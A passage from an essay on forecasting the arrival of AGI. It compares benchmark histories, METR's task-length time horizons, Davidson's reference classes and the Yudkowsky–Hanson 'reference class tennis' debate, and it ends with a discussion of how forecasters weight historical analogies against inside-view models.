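Earlier AI milestones are a closer comparison. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess, and 47 years later, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go took about as long, from the first programs in the late 1960s to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016. If AGI had also taken 47 years, counting from the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, it would have arrived in 2003.

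AI has met recent challenges much faster. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A forecaster who thought of AGI as one more benchmark might expect it within a year or two of somebody writing a suitable test.

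Part of the problem with this is where the count starts. People usually write a benchmark once models can do a little of it, so the 14 months cover only the end of a much longer effort. The same result took 70 years if we count from Dartmouth. Chess looks slow by comparison because its count starts near the beginning of computing.

Benchmarks that AI has beaten are also a selected group, because people had to think the tasks were within reach and be able to score the answers. Developers can most readily train AI on tasks with easily checked answers. The research group METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A list of milestones already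 met leaves out challenges like these. A fair estimate would include them and how long they have stayed open, as AI Impacts did with unsolved conjectures.

A forecaster could also count discoveries instead of achievements. The model in Epoch AI's review that does this takes the rate of discovery from data, but it has to start with a guess at what fraction of the discoveries needed for AGI people have already made, and that guess has a large effect on the answer. The model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. AI's own history can therefore support a date a year or two away or one after the year 3000, depending on what the forecaster counts.

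### The length of tasks AI can complete

Benchmarks with a fixed set of questions stop being informative once models can answer nearly all of them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's measure, which can keep rising. METR records how long skilled people take on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

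*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more long tasks and again found a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period. Progress since 2024 has been faster, with a doubling time of four months according to Newsroom America. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and suggests a median of three years to AGI, although it forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

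The current level is harder to pin down. In January, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too low. But the 95% range for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

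Getting a date from the trend also requires a target. Suppose that AI can now do tasks that take a person 8 hours, and that AGI will arrive when it can do tasks that take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The target is 250 times longer, or about 8 doublings. These would take 2.7 years at four months each, or 4.6 years at seven months each.

Nothing in the data favors a target of 2,000 hours, though. One could argue for a month's work, because people divide most larger projects into pieces of that size, or for a whole career. Making the target ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings, which take 1.1 years at the faster pace and 1.9 at the slower. The wait is 1.5 to 2.7 years with a target of 200 hours, and about three times as long, 4.4 to 7.8 years, with a target of 80,000 hours, roughly a career.

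It is also unclear whether completing software tasks of any length would amount to AGI, which has to do far more than write software. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several factors of ten, and each factor of ten takes another 3.3 doublings. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. It measures task length by how long the work takes people new to the project, who are slower than experienced staff. The measure also requires success only half the time.

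Uncertainty about the human times has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date by five to eight months.

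Extending the trend also means assuming that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some past doublings were therefore unusually easy, and future ones may take longer.

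Evidence from real work is a bigger problem for the short dates. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times longer than those OpenAI saw internally and 41 times longer than those Google saw. A constant gap of that size would be about five doublings and would delay the date by two or three years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer than four months, which affects the date far more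 than the gap does. Four months of data from one company are limited evidence, but they come from the kind of work that AGI would have to do.

Any of these dates also requires the trend to continue. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, if we knew only that the trend has lasted about seven years, we might expect it to last another seven on average, with a 22% chance of it ending within two. The 22% is 2/(7 + 2), from the formula for past projects with m set to 1. By the same formula, the trend has a 72% chance of lasting the further 2.7 years in the illustration and a 60% chance of lasting 4.6.

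### Why the dates differ

The growth-mode model reaches even odds after about 11 doublings, and the task-length illustration reaches its target after 8. Their dates differ mostly because a doubling takes 20 years for the world economy and four to seven months for AI tasks. A forecaster choosing between these classes is mostly deciding whether AGI depends on the pace of the whole economy or on the pace of AI.

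Forecasts from project base rates and from the task-length trend also differ because they respond differently to another year without AGI. Such a year lowers the yearly chance in Davidson's formula and the chance per doubling in the growth-mode model. In the task-length trend, a year in which horizons keep growing completes two or three of the remaining doublings. The same year can therefore push the base-rate forecast later while leaving the task-length forecast on schedule.

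The table gives each class's forecast as of the end of 2026, assuming that AGI has not arrived by then. However, the figures for computation start from the end of 2020, Roodman's start from 2019, and those for discoveries in AI date from about 2022–23. A dash means that the class gives no usable probability. The classes also forecast different events, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Class | What it forecasts | By 2036 | By 2100 | Median or implied date |
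|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of a scientific field (1/300 to 1/50) | AGI | 2.6–7.8% | 17–38% | 2395–2145 |
| Transformative technologies | AGI | at most 4.8% | at most 27% | 2225 at the earliest |
| Other technologies now sought | AGI | at most 5.6% | at most 30% | 2195 at the earliest |
| Mathematical conjectures | AGI | 4.0% | 24% | about 2265 |
| AI research growing 11% a year | AGI | 5.3% | – | – |
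| Growth in training computation | AGI | 7–13% | – | – |
| Growth modes, exponential | A faster growth mode | 4% | 23% | about 2250 |
| Growth modes, Pareto | A faster growth mode | 1% | 8% | after 5000 |
| Roodman's curve | An explosion in growth | about 10% | nearly 100% | 2047 |
| Discoveries in AI | AGI or transformative AI | 4–8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Chess, timed from Shannon's paper | AGI, timed from 1956 | – | – | 2003 |
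| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A high score on a new test | – | – | 14 months after launch |
| Task length, 2,000-hour target | Year-long software tasks | – | – | 2029–2031 |

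## Deciding which reference classes to admit

The dates in the table run from 2003 to after 5000, so for a forecaster who uses only one class, the choice of class more or less determines the date. Two people who disagree about AGI can each find a class that supports what they already thought, without making an arithmetic error. Answering the other side's reference class with one that favours your own conclusion is called reference class tennis when both sides do it.

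### Reference class tennis

The phrase "reference class tennis" comes from arguments on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky was using it by November 2009. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, the pseudonymous blogger taw (2009) discussed how far to trust scientific warnings such as those about global warming. taw pointed out that such warnings come from mainstream scientists, but that they also resemble politicised science and predictions of catastrophe, which he thought had very poor records. Yudkowsky commented that a remarkable number of disputes end in "a game of reference class tennis". He thought this happened because beliefs rest partly on intuition, and people try to share their intuitions by pointing to whatever cases seem similar to them.

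taw then turned to AI in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010). He was writing about belief in the Singularity, which Yudkowsky takes to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. taw put this belief in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave the class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky replied by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he also scored at zero, and added "PONG."

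Hanson had already put the same event in the class of jumps in economic growth, so he expected the whole economy to speed up again. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky proposed his own class, with two past members, the origin of life and the point at which human design began to work alongside evolution. He concluded from these that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look absurdly cautious.

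taw's class is the weakest of the three. Even if every such belief has failed, that does not make the chance zero. By Laplace's rule, a hundred failures and no successes leave a chance of 1/102 for the next case. The result also depends on counting beliefs and not changes. Several people in the discussion objected that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world, and Davidson, who counts changes, finds two in ten thousand years. Neither way of counting is complete. A list of great changes leaves out the predictions that failed, and a list of famous prophecies leaves out the industrialists who correctly expected machines to change everything.

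Yudkowsky's class has a different limitation. It contains two events in the roughly four billion years since life began, a rate of one in two billion a year, and nobody would forecast AGI from that. His class is about how large the change might be. The players were mostly arguing over what AI would do to the world, and a class that helps answer that question may be useless for predicting when AGI will arrive.

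### What the experiments support

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for some predictions. In one experiment he cites, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. They would have made better predictions by remembering when they finished last year and ignoring their plans.

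Yudkowsky objects to applying this result to AI. The growth forecast assumes that forecasters can learn something about the next jump in growth from earlier ones. It also assumes that thinking about how AI works would only make the estimate worse, so they should rely on the earlier jumps alone. Data on farming and industry bear on the first assumption, but the evidence for the second comes from shoppers and students. Yudkowsky argues that this evidence applies only where the past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, and where similar forces produced them all.

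The outside view helps students because they usually err in the same direction. The direction of error is much less clear when people forecast AGI from the details of AI. Cotra's forecast of task lengths, for example, was too low.

Yudkowsky's other argument is that whatever happens, some reference class will fit, so a good fit afterwards is no evidence that anyone could have picked the right class in advance. If one AI system rapidly improves itself and outstrips everything else, people will say that AI was like the origin of life and unlike the invention of farming. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say the reverse. If nothing happens, they will compare the predictions to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

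Every outcome resembles some class of past cases, which is a serious problem for a single forecast but less so for a long series of them. Hanson suggested collecting many past disputes and recording which view each style of argument favoured and which view proved right. With enough disputes, one could learn which kinds of class tend to predict well.

Yudkowsky prefers what he calls the weak inside view, which means using cause and effect to make vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very fast. taw doubted that such predictions beat chance, and Hanson was also sceptical. Even if the predictions are accurate, the method gives no probability of AGI by 2036. Yudkowsky wrote in 2005 that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed". Someone who has to plan for AGI needs a probability anyway, and if they reject every reference class,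 they will have to get it some other way.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in the comments that he had not tried to end the debate. He had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people, and had kept discussing them long after the post on growth. He also regards the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale that describes the kind of abstraction a forecaster uses. Outside views use surface features that people already know to be useful, such as how fast an economy grows. Inside views use concepts about a thing's internal workings, such as "self-improving", and longer chains of inference. Hanson thinks the main issue is how well grounded the abstractions are, and he thought Yudkowsky's were poorly grounded.

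Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but said he had done so in this post by warning readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, and by attributing inside views to a wish to show off. Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could continue the debate once Hanson had declared his own abstractions closer to the surface. He proposed listing the underlying events without their labels and seeing how much they suggest about AI. He thought the invention of farming, described that way, suggests very little about a machine that rewrites itself. Hanson was willing to compare abstractions openly, including their track records, but wanted "intelligence" and "self-improving" to be examined in the same way.

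Grounding and relevance are both useful tests, but they can favour different classes, so the classes a forecaster admits will tend to depend on which test they care about more. The age of a mathematical conjecture is very well grounded, since anyone can look up when it was posed and proved. But without the label "hard intellectual problems", a list of conjectures and dates has little to do with building AGI. METR's task lengths are much more relevant, but they depend on estimates of how long people would take and on the choice of tasks.

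### The reference class problem in philosophy

Philosophers have long known that one thing can belong to many classes, and that the frequency of an outcome can differ between them. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of meeting a bear, arguing that most land mammals are not dangerous but most carnivorous predators are. taw replied that most carnivorous predators are probably tiny insects, and that "animals bigger than me" might be a better class.

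The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well for the bear, because there are records of how often bears attack people, so there is no need to consider land mammals in general. Another commenter suggested that taw do much the same by looking only at cases that belong to all of his competing classes.

Combining Davidson's scientific goals with his transformative technologies leaves an empty class, because no scientific field set out to bring about the Neolithic or the Industrial Revolution. If the forecaster goes back to a broader class, the statistics are poor. The mathematical conjectures have good statistics, but AGI is not a mathematical conjecture, and Davidson considers that class the least informative of his four. Reichenbach's rule therefore selects none of these classes.

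Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only accounts that define probability as a frequency but also others, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. Some versions avoid it, but only by failing to explain why anyone should be guided by the resulting numbers. For example, a forecaster can avoid naming a class by saying that 10% is simply her own degree of belief, but this gives nobody else a reason to adopt that figure.

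Hájek removes part of the problem by treating every probability as conditional on something. The chance of AGI by 2036, given only that it is the goal of a scientific field, can differ from the chance given only that it would transform society. The two numbers do not contradict each other because they are conditional on different facts. But he concedes that this leaves the practical problem of deciding which number to act on. AGI fits both descriptions, and there are no past cases from which to learn the chance given both.

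*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that the reference class problem gets easier when predicting for many individuals at once. Suppose a hospital has two models that use different reference classes and make different predictions for a thousand patients. The hospital can wait to see what happens to those patients and correct whichever model did worse. The paper also holds that statistics alone cannot settle an individual case, and the arrival of AGI is an individual case.

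### Saying what kind of comparison it is

People also disagree about reference classes because they use "outside view" for methods that don't involve one. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) lists methods he had heard people call outside views, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. Cotra's forecast appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

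Kokotajlo objects that these methods benefit undeservedly from the good reputation of reference classes. Someone who says that AGI soon is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea weird. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method. He would keep "reference class" for close comparisons with a good number of cases, and use "analogy" where the cases are few or the similarity is weak. Freitas-Groff (2023) hedges this way in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calling the available comparisons for the risk of an AI catastrophe reference classes "or at least analogies".

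By that standard, the conjectures are a reference class, though perhaps the wrong one. The two great transformations and Hanson's growth modes are analogies. The task-length forecast extends a single trend, so its credibility depends on how often such trends continue. Estimating that requires a separate reference class of past technology trends that people extrapolated several years ahead.

Kokotajlo's advice makes it easier to see what someone is relying on, but it would not have stopped the game of reference class tennis, because taw had already named his class exactly and other people could do the same with theirs.

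### Is AI a normal technology?

The argument has continued with better evidence and much the same structure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They think AI is important but expect its effects to take decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Factories, for example, took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign them around it.

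Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people are adopting AI much faster than this comparison suggests, and that AI, unlike electricity, may come to do the research that improves it. That difference takes AI out of the class of ordinary inventions for much the same reason Yudkowsky gave in 2010.

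In a later joint statement, members of the two camps agreed on more than the titles suggest. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until some strong form of AGI exists, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of the dispute was therefore about when AI would stop being a normal technology, which is close to the question the reference class was supposed to help answer.

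The forty years in the electricity example also measure adoption rather than the arrival of a technology, because they began when factories could already buy electric power. A similar delay for AI would postpone transformative AI, which requires a changed economy, but AGI would already exist when the delay began. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption could also hold back AI's abilities, because AI needs experience of real work to improve, but the history of factories cannot support that claim about how AI develops.

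### Checks on the choice

No rule picks the right classes for AGI, but a forecaster can make it harder to pick them for the wrong reasons.

The simplest precaution is to write down the classes before working out their dates. In his 2005 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky warned that people who already have an answer in mind will let it influence both the class they choose and the cases they remember. Hanson had proposed a class of past events that someone had predicted and insisted were unprecedented. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson had not chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

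Writing the list first stops a forecaster from quietly dropping a class whose date she dislikes. It does less to keep her from favouring one side, because anyone who follows AI already knows that economic history gives later dates than recent progress does. It is sometimes reasonable to reconsider a class after seeing its result. Davidson says he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final probability to limit his inputs, and some of this is sensible, as when he rejected Laplace's rule for what it implied about the first years of AI research. Rejecting a class because it gives too high a chance of AGI by 2036 is much harder to defend, since the class is meant to estimate that chance.

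Another precaution is to include classes that move the forecast in opposite directions, as Davidson deliberately did. This prevents a one-sided list, but the balance depends on what the forecaster already considers high and low. All four of Davidson's classes have medians after 2100, even with his optimistic figure for scientific goals, so his list only balanced late dates against very late ones. Adding the task-length trend would have changed the range far more than any adjustment to the four, although nobody had measured that trend in 2021.

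Forecasters also benefit from asking how alike the members of a class are. Yudkowsky's standard compares how much the new case differs from the old ones with how much the old ones differ from each other, so a class of very different things passes easily. The ambitious scientific goals in Davidson's class took 15 to 148 years, so AGI could take a century and still look typical. A forecaster can admit such a class, but has to accept the wide range of dates it gives and not quote only the median.

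A related test is to change the boundary of the class slightly and see how much the forecast changes. One commenter on taw's post argued that a useful class should be "hard to vary". taw's own class fails this test, because replacing beliefs in a new world with enormous changes in society turns a record of no successes into a record of several. Davidson's class of transformative technologies does better. Counting only the Industrial Revolution gives an upper limit of 2.9% for AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2026. Counting two transformations gives 4.8%, and four gives 6.9%. These differences matter, but they do not reverse the conclusion. Passing the test does not show that a class is relevant. Removing a few conjectures from the list of conjectures would hardly change the forecast, whether or not conjectures are relevant to AGI.

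Classes can also share cases, which makes them look like more evidence than they are. The Industrial Revolution is one of Davidson's two transformations, one of Hanson's growth modes, and a large part of Roodman's curve. Steam power is also on Davidson's list of scientific goals. Suppose that a forecaster starts with even odds on whether AGI will come this century, and that each of two classes provides evidence that is four times as probable if AGI will not come as if it will. If the evidence is independent, the chance of AGI falls to 1 in 17, or about 6%. If both classes are based on the same history, it should fall only to 1 in 5, or 20%.

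Comparing lists of cases will catch the obvious overlaps between classes but miss the assumptions they share. Davidson's four classes contain mostly different cases, but he uses the same formula and start date for all of them, so an error in either would affect all four.

Finally, a forecaster can test a class by applying it to other technologies. taw's reasoning would have ruled out nearly every invention, since none existed before somebody built it. A class can also make a technology's arrival seem too likely. A reader of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, a copy of Davidson's introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that his method should also work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and medicine that extends life faster than people age.

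If people had pursued all four of these technologies since 1956 as seriously as AGI, a first-trial probability of 1/300 would give each a 17% chance of arriving by 2100, or about 0.7 expected arrivals in total. A first-trial probability of 1/50 would give each a 38% chance, or about 1.5 expected arrivals. Neither result is plainly absurd, so this check doesn't rule out either probability. It works best against extreme claims. It is also harder to use now than in 2021, because AGI might itself deliver several of the other technologies, which would make their chances of arriving correlated.

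These checks remove only a few rows from the table. The figures for chess and FrontierMath go, because each comes from a single case. Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's curve can both stay, but they should count as two readings of the same history. Davidson's transformative technologies can stay as an upper limit. The scientific goals and the task-length trend also remain, and their medians are more than a century apart.

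## Setting weights by judgment

The remaining classes still give estimates that are decades or centuries apart, so a forecaster has to decide how much each should count. Most people do this by judging how much AGI resembles the members of each class, then choosing a set of weights or sometimes just a final number.

### Davidson's four classes

Davidson recommends listing the classes, getting a first-trial probability from each, and weighting each by its relevance to AGI, either with a formal sum or more loosely. In practice, he "did not find it useful to use a precise formula" and rated the classes in words.

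| Class | First-trial probability | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of a scientific field | Estimates of 1/300 and 1/50, lower limit of 1/3000 | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies | Upper limit of 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Other technologies now sought | Upper limit of 1/100 or 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Mathematical conjectures | Estimate of 1/170 | Least informative |

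His reasons mostly concern how typical a member of the class AGI would be, how convincing the argument from the class is, and how similar its members are. AGI is a fairly typical scientific goal because well-funded organisations are explicitly trying to build it, though it may be more ambitious than most. The argument is direct, since a technology is more likely to arrive if a serious field is working on it. The class's weak point is that scientific fields vary widely in how well and how fast they succeed.

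Mathematical conjectures are more alike, at least in kind, because each is a precise statement that somebody eventually proves or refutes. But Davidson doubts that building AGI is much like resolving a conjecture, so he ranks this class last.

How similar the members of a class are also affects how firmly to hold an estimate. When the members differ widely in difficulty, or when several classes fit AGI but give different estimates, Davidson suggests imagining a shorter record before the first trial, so that each real failure counts for more. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, imagining half a success instead of one lowers the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2026, from 2.6% to 2.2%.

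These ratings compare the four classes only with each other. Davidson chose the classes because he could get a usable figure from each, and says they are not necessarily the most relevant to AGI.

### Combining limits with estimates

Two of the four classes give only upper limits, and a forecaster can't average a limit as if it were an estimate. If she averages the two estimates, 1/300 and 1/170, she gets about 1/217, which implies a 3.4% chance of AGI by 2036. If she then includes the upper limits of 1/130 and 1/100, the average rises to about 1/149 and the chance rises to 4.4%, even though those limits come from arguments that the chance can't be very high.

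A better method is to use the limit only to remove values that are too high, so that it can never raise the forecast. Suppose that, after considering scientific goals alone, she gives 25% weight to a first-trial probability of 1/50, 50% to 1/300 and 25% to 1/3000. These imply chances of 7.8%, 2.6% and 0.3% by 2036, with a weighted average of 3.3%. The limit of 1/130 rules out 1/50. If she trusts the limit completely, she drops that value and scales up the other weights to 67% and 33%, and her forecast falls to 1.9%. If she thinks the argument for the limit has an even chance of being sound, her forecast is 2.6%, halfway between 3.3% and 1.9%.

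Davidson combined his limits and estimates less formally. He chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, preferred the higher end, and said that if he had to pick a number it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". The range excludes his optimistic estimate of 1/50 for scientific goals, which exceeds both upper limits. It extends a little above the limit of 1/130 from transformative technologies because he treated all the limits as suggestive and let other considerations override them. His pick matches his conservative estimate for scientific goals, the class he rated highest. He also thought people could reasonably differ from his figures by at least a factor of three in either direction. A factor of three around 1/300 gives 1/900 to 1/100, which is almost the same as his range.

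In an example with made-up numbers, Davidson shows that giving a class a low weight can also mean setting it aside. Hard problems in computer science suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/60, while two other classes suggest a value between 1/1000 and 1/100. His imaginary forecaster gives the computer science problems less weight because AGI seems more like a large collection of such problems than like any one of them. Her final range is 1/1000 to 1/100, which excludes 1/60. In a weighted average, even a small weight on the computer science problems would have moved the answer towards 1/60.

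### Should the best data get the least weight?

Davidson gave the least weight to the class with the best data, mathematical conjectures. This is defensible because the data can show how quickly mathematicians resolve conjectures, but not how much harder or easier AGI is than a conjecture. If the estimated resolution rate is accurate to within 20%, but AGI could be ten times harder or easier than a typical conjecture, perfect data would remove the 20% error but not the tenfold uncertainty about difficulty.

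For scientific goals, the data are a large part of the problem, because Davidson had only a list of successes. A count of the targets that fields set themselves, including those they missed, could change the estimate a great deal and would probably improve the forecast more than further work on conjectures.

Davidson's low weight for conjectures made little difference to the result. Averaging the 4.0% chance from conjectures with the 2.6% from his preferred 1/300 gives 3.3% with equal weights, and 3.0% if conjectures get a quarter of the weight. Because anyone can call a well-measured class irrelevant, the low weight would be harder to defend if he had used it to dismiss an unwelcome result.

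### Combining several views and then adjusting

A 2013 proposal extends this kind of weighting to hard forecasts in general. Forecasters would combine several outside views, weighted by relevance, and then adjust the result using an inside view. Its example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. You might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and your usual liking for Asian food, giving more weight to whichever has predicted your enjoyment best. But if you have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, you should adjust the prediction, because none of those sources reflects the fruit's effect.

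Both steps are harder for AGI. A diner can learn from hundreds of meals how reliable a friend's advice is, but nobody has seen AGI arrive. The adjustment is also much larger. The fruit is a rare exception to a method that usually works, whereas the historical classes leave out nearly everything people have learned about AI since 1956.

One self-described non-expert spent about 40 hours applying a similar method to AI and published all his weights. He gave 20% of the total weight to his inside-view forecast of transformative AI and 80% to his outside-view forecast, which was an average of other forecasts.

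| Forecast | Weight within the outside view | Share of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model based on brains | 20% | 16% |
| Davidson's method with Davidson's inputs | 20% | 16% |
| Davidson's method using only transformative technologies | 30% | 24% |
| A 2016 survey of AI researchers | 10% | 8% |
| Two people who expected AI soon | 10% | 8% |
| One person who expected it late | 10% | 8% |
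| His own inside view | – | 20% |

He then tried to correct for bias by adding three years to the dates in the inside-view forecast, multiplying its probabilities by 1.1, and adding seven years to the dates in half of the outside-view forecast. The result was a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 37% by 2100.

Because the forecaster published his weights, other people can see what drove the answer. Davidson's method supplied 40% of it, mostly through the class of transformative technologies, which Davidson himself used only as an upper limit. The inside view had less effect. It gave only about a 20% chance by 2100, partly because the forecaster thought AGI probably wouldn't transform the economy, a view one reader found very hard to believe. Doubling that 20% would have added only about four percentage points to the final figure.

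Only half of Kokotajlo's outside view came from reference classes. The rest came from a model of the computation AGI needs and from other people's opinions, and he would rather name these sources than call them an outside view. The weights on people's opinions are especially hard to interpret. He gave 10% to people who expect AI early and 10% to someone who expects it late, but the effect of these weights depends on which people he happened to choose, even though they look balanced. A reader suggested that he should have chosen people for the quality of their reasoning instead.

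### Samotsvety's shift to the inside view

Forecasts by the team Samotsvety show how much a change of weights can matter. In 2022 the team gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. When eight members forecast again in January 2023, their average was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a median of 2041. Within months, the forecast chance of AGI by late 2042 had risen from about a third to about a half.

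Samotsvety (2023) gave several reasons for its earlier dates. Its members had spent more time on the question and had used the latest AI systems. Some still gave substantial weight to sceptical figures from Davidson's method and Laplace's rule, but the team had moved towards "more direct considerations", such as how AI might progress year by year, how likely a slowdown was, and whether China and Taiwan would go to war. Epoch AI considered the shift from outside-view to inside-view models a large factor in the earlier dates.

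Suppose the outside view gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2042 and the inside view gave 60%. A forecast of 32% would then imply a 44% weight on the inside view, and a forecast of 50% would imply an 80% weight. Samotsvety published no such weights, and its members probably changed their inside views as well. But with views this far apart, nearly doubling the weight on the inside view is enough to explain the whole change from 32% to 50%.

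Moving weight to the inside view was reasonable if the forecasters had learned something from the new AI systems about how far away AGI was, because historical classes contain no information about those systems. It would have been less reasonable if the forecasters had merely heard more arguments for early dates than for late ones. Samotsvety listed this danger among the things the team had spent time considering. After their discussions, its members' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2050 still ranged from 44% to 75%.

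### Karnofsky's unstated weights

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, an essay from 2021, gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He summarised the evidence in a table but did not say how much each part counted. Three of his sources gave probabilities:

| Source | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
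| Cotra's model | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's method | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, found the forecast reasonable but recommended that Karnofsky explain how he derived it from his sources, for example by stating the weights in numbers or words. Without that explanation, a reader who thinks historical classes deserve a lot of weight can't tell whether Karnofsky agrees, because very different weights would fit his forecast. If he had averaged only the survey and Davidson's method, a 7% weight on Davidson's method would produce his figure for 2100. If he had averaged only Cotra's model and Davidson's method, that weight would have to be 22%. Either average would also give 44–48% by 2060, close to his rounded figure.

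Simon and Vasco also calculated their own weights: 30% for the survey, 65% for Cotra's model and 5% for Davidson's method. They fitted a curve to each forecast and gave less weight to the more spread-out ones. This is standard when several instruments measure the same thing with known errors. But the spread of an AGI forecast shows how uncertain its author was, not how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Davidson's method has a very wide spread because it makes few assumptions about how AI works, so it gets little weight for being cautious, and a forecast that was confident and wrong would get more.

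Karnofsky may have used Davidson's work to decide how much evidence an early date requires, rather than averaging it with the other two probability estimates. He listed it separately from them, under "burden of proof". If the history of technology had made transformative AI this century look almost impossible, he would have needed very strong evidence to forecast it. He concluded from Davidson's 8% that an early arrival should not be too surprising, and based his dates mainly on other evidence. Simon and Vasco quote him elsewhere as saying that his best guesses were similar to those of Cotra's model.

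Using a reference class this way avoids treating a rough analogy as a precise forecast, but it doesn't remove the need for weights. The forecaster still has to decide how far strong evidence from AI should move her from 8%.

### Weights in recent forecasts

More recent forecasts tend to start from evidence about AI itself and use historical classes, if at all, for the later dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. A forecast based mostly on Davidson's classes could hardly have moved in that time.

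The group has a detailed model of AI progress, and its members adjust the results by judgment. In early 2026, Eli Lifland's median for the software milestone was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

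Giving weight to a historical class has a very different effect from shifting a model's dates by a year or two. Suppose a model puts the probability of AGI by 2040 close to 100%, and a forecaster gives it 90% weight, with the other 10% on a historical class whose first-trial probability is 1/300. Her median moves only to the date at which the model's probability of AGI reaches 56%. But she now assigns about an 8% chance to AGI arriving after 2100 or never, and a small shift in the model's dates would not have produced that.

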